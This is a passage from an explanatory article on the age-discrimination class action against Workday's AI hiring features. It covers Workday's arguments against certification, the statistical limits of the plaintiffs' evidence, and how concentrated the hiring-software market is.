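In two filings on November 10, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that the three disputed features (Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters) came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people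 who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a rough test of whether findings carry over. If it is accurate, a rejection through Workday's platform is not evidence that its AI was responsible. But most applications fail at any employer, so declarations like these could not reveal a moderate effect. If employers with the feature rejected 97% of older applicants and the others rejected 94%, the plaintiffs' experiences would look much the same, even though the others accepted older applicants at twice the rate.

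These are Workday's arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether any of the three features has a disparate impact.

The government has not brought a similar case. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had not filed its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI even before the 2025 executive order on disparate impact. The ACLU's complaint against HireVue and Intuit concerns one applicant at one employer, so it does not test whether a finding at one of a vendor's customers applies to the others.

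### How concentrated the market is

Mobley suspects that Workday's software flagged his profile and blocked him at every company that used it. The Wall Street Journal's *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots* reports that specialists in hiring software doubt this because employers set their own criteria in closed systems that should not exchange information. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers in the pymetrics study, points out that the underlying scoring algorithms can still shut out certain applicants. The two views are compatible because a scoring model used by several employers may rate a résumé low for similar jobs at all of them, even if the companies share no records.

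The largest vendors have enough customers for this to matter. Besides its Fortune 100 clients, HireVue had eight of the ten largest US federal agencies as customers as of May 2023. Workday reportedly has two-thirds of the Fortune 500 as customers, and it says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say more than 356 million applications were submitted through the company's recruiting product in 2024.

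None of these figures measures the share of applicants whom one algorithm screens. An employer can be a customer of both companies, and a Workday customer may use the software only to store applications. Of the roughly 600 employers in Workday's comparison, fewer than one in five had enabled a disputed feature. These were the employers to which the plaintiffs had applied, so the share among all customers could be quite different, but the comparison shows how far a count of customers can overstate an algorithm's reach.

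Counting vendors can understate concentration, because competing products may send résumés to the same language model. A weakness in that model could then appear in both products. How many applicants it affected would depend on each product's prompt and cut-off, and on whether recruiters looked beyond the top of the ranked list.
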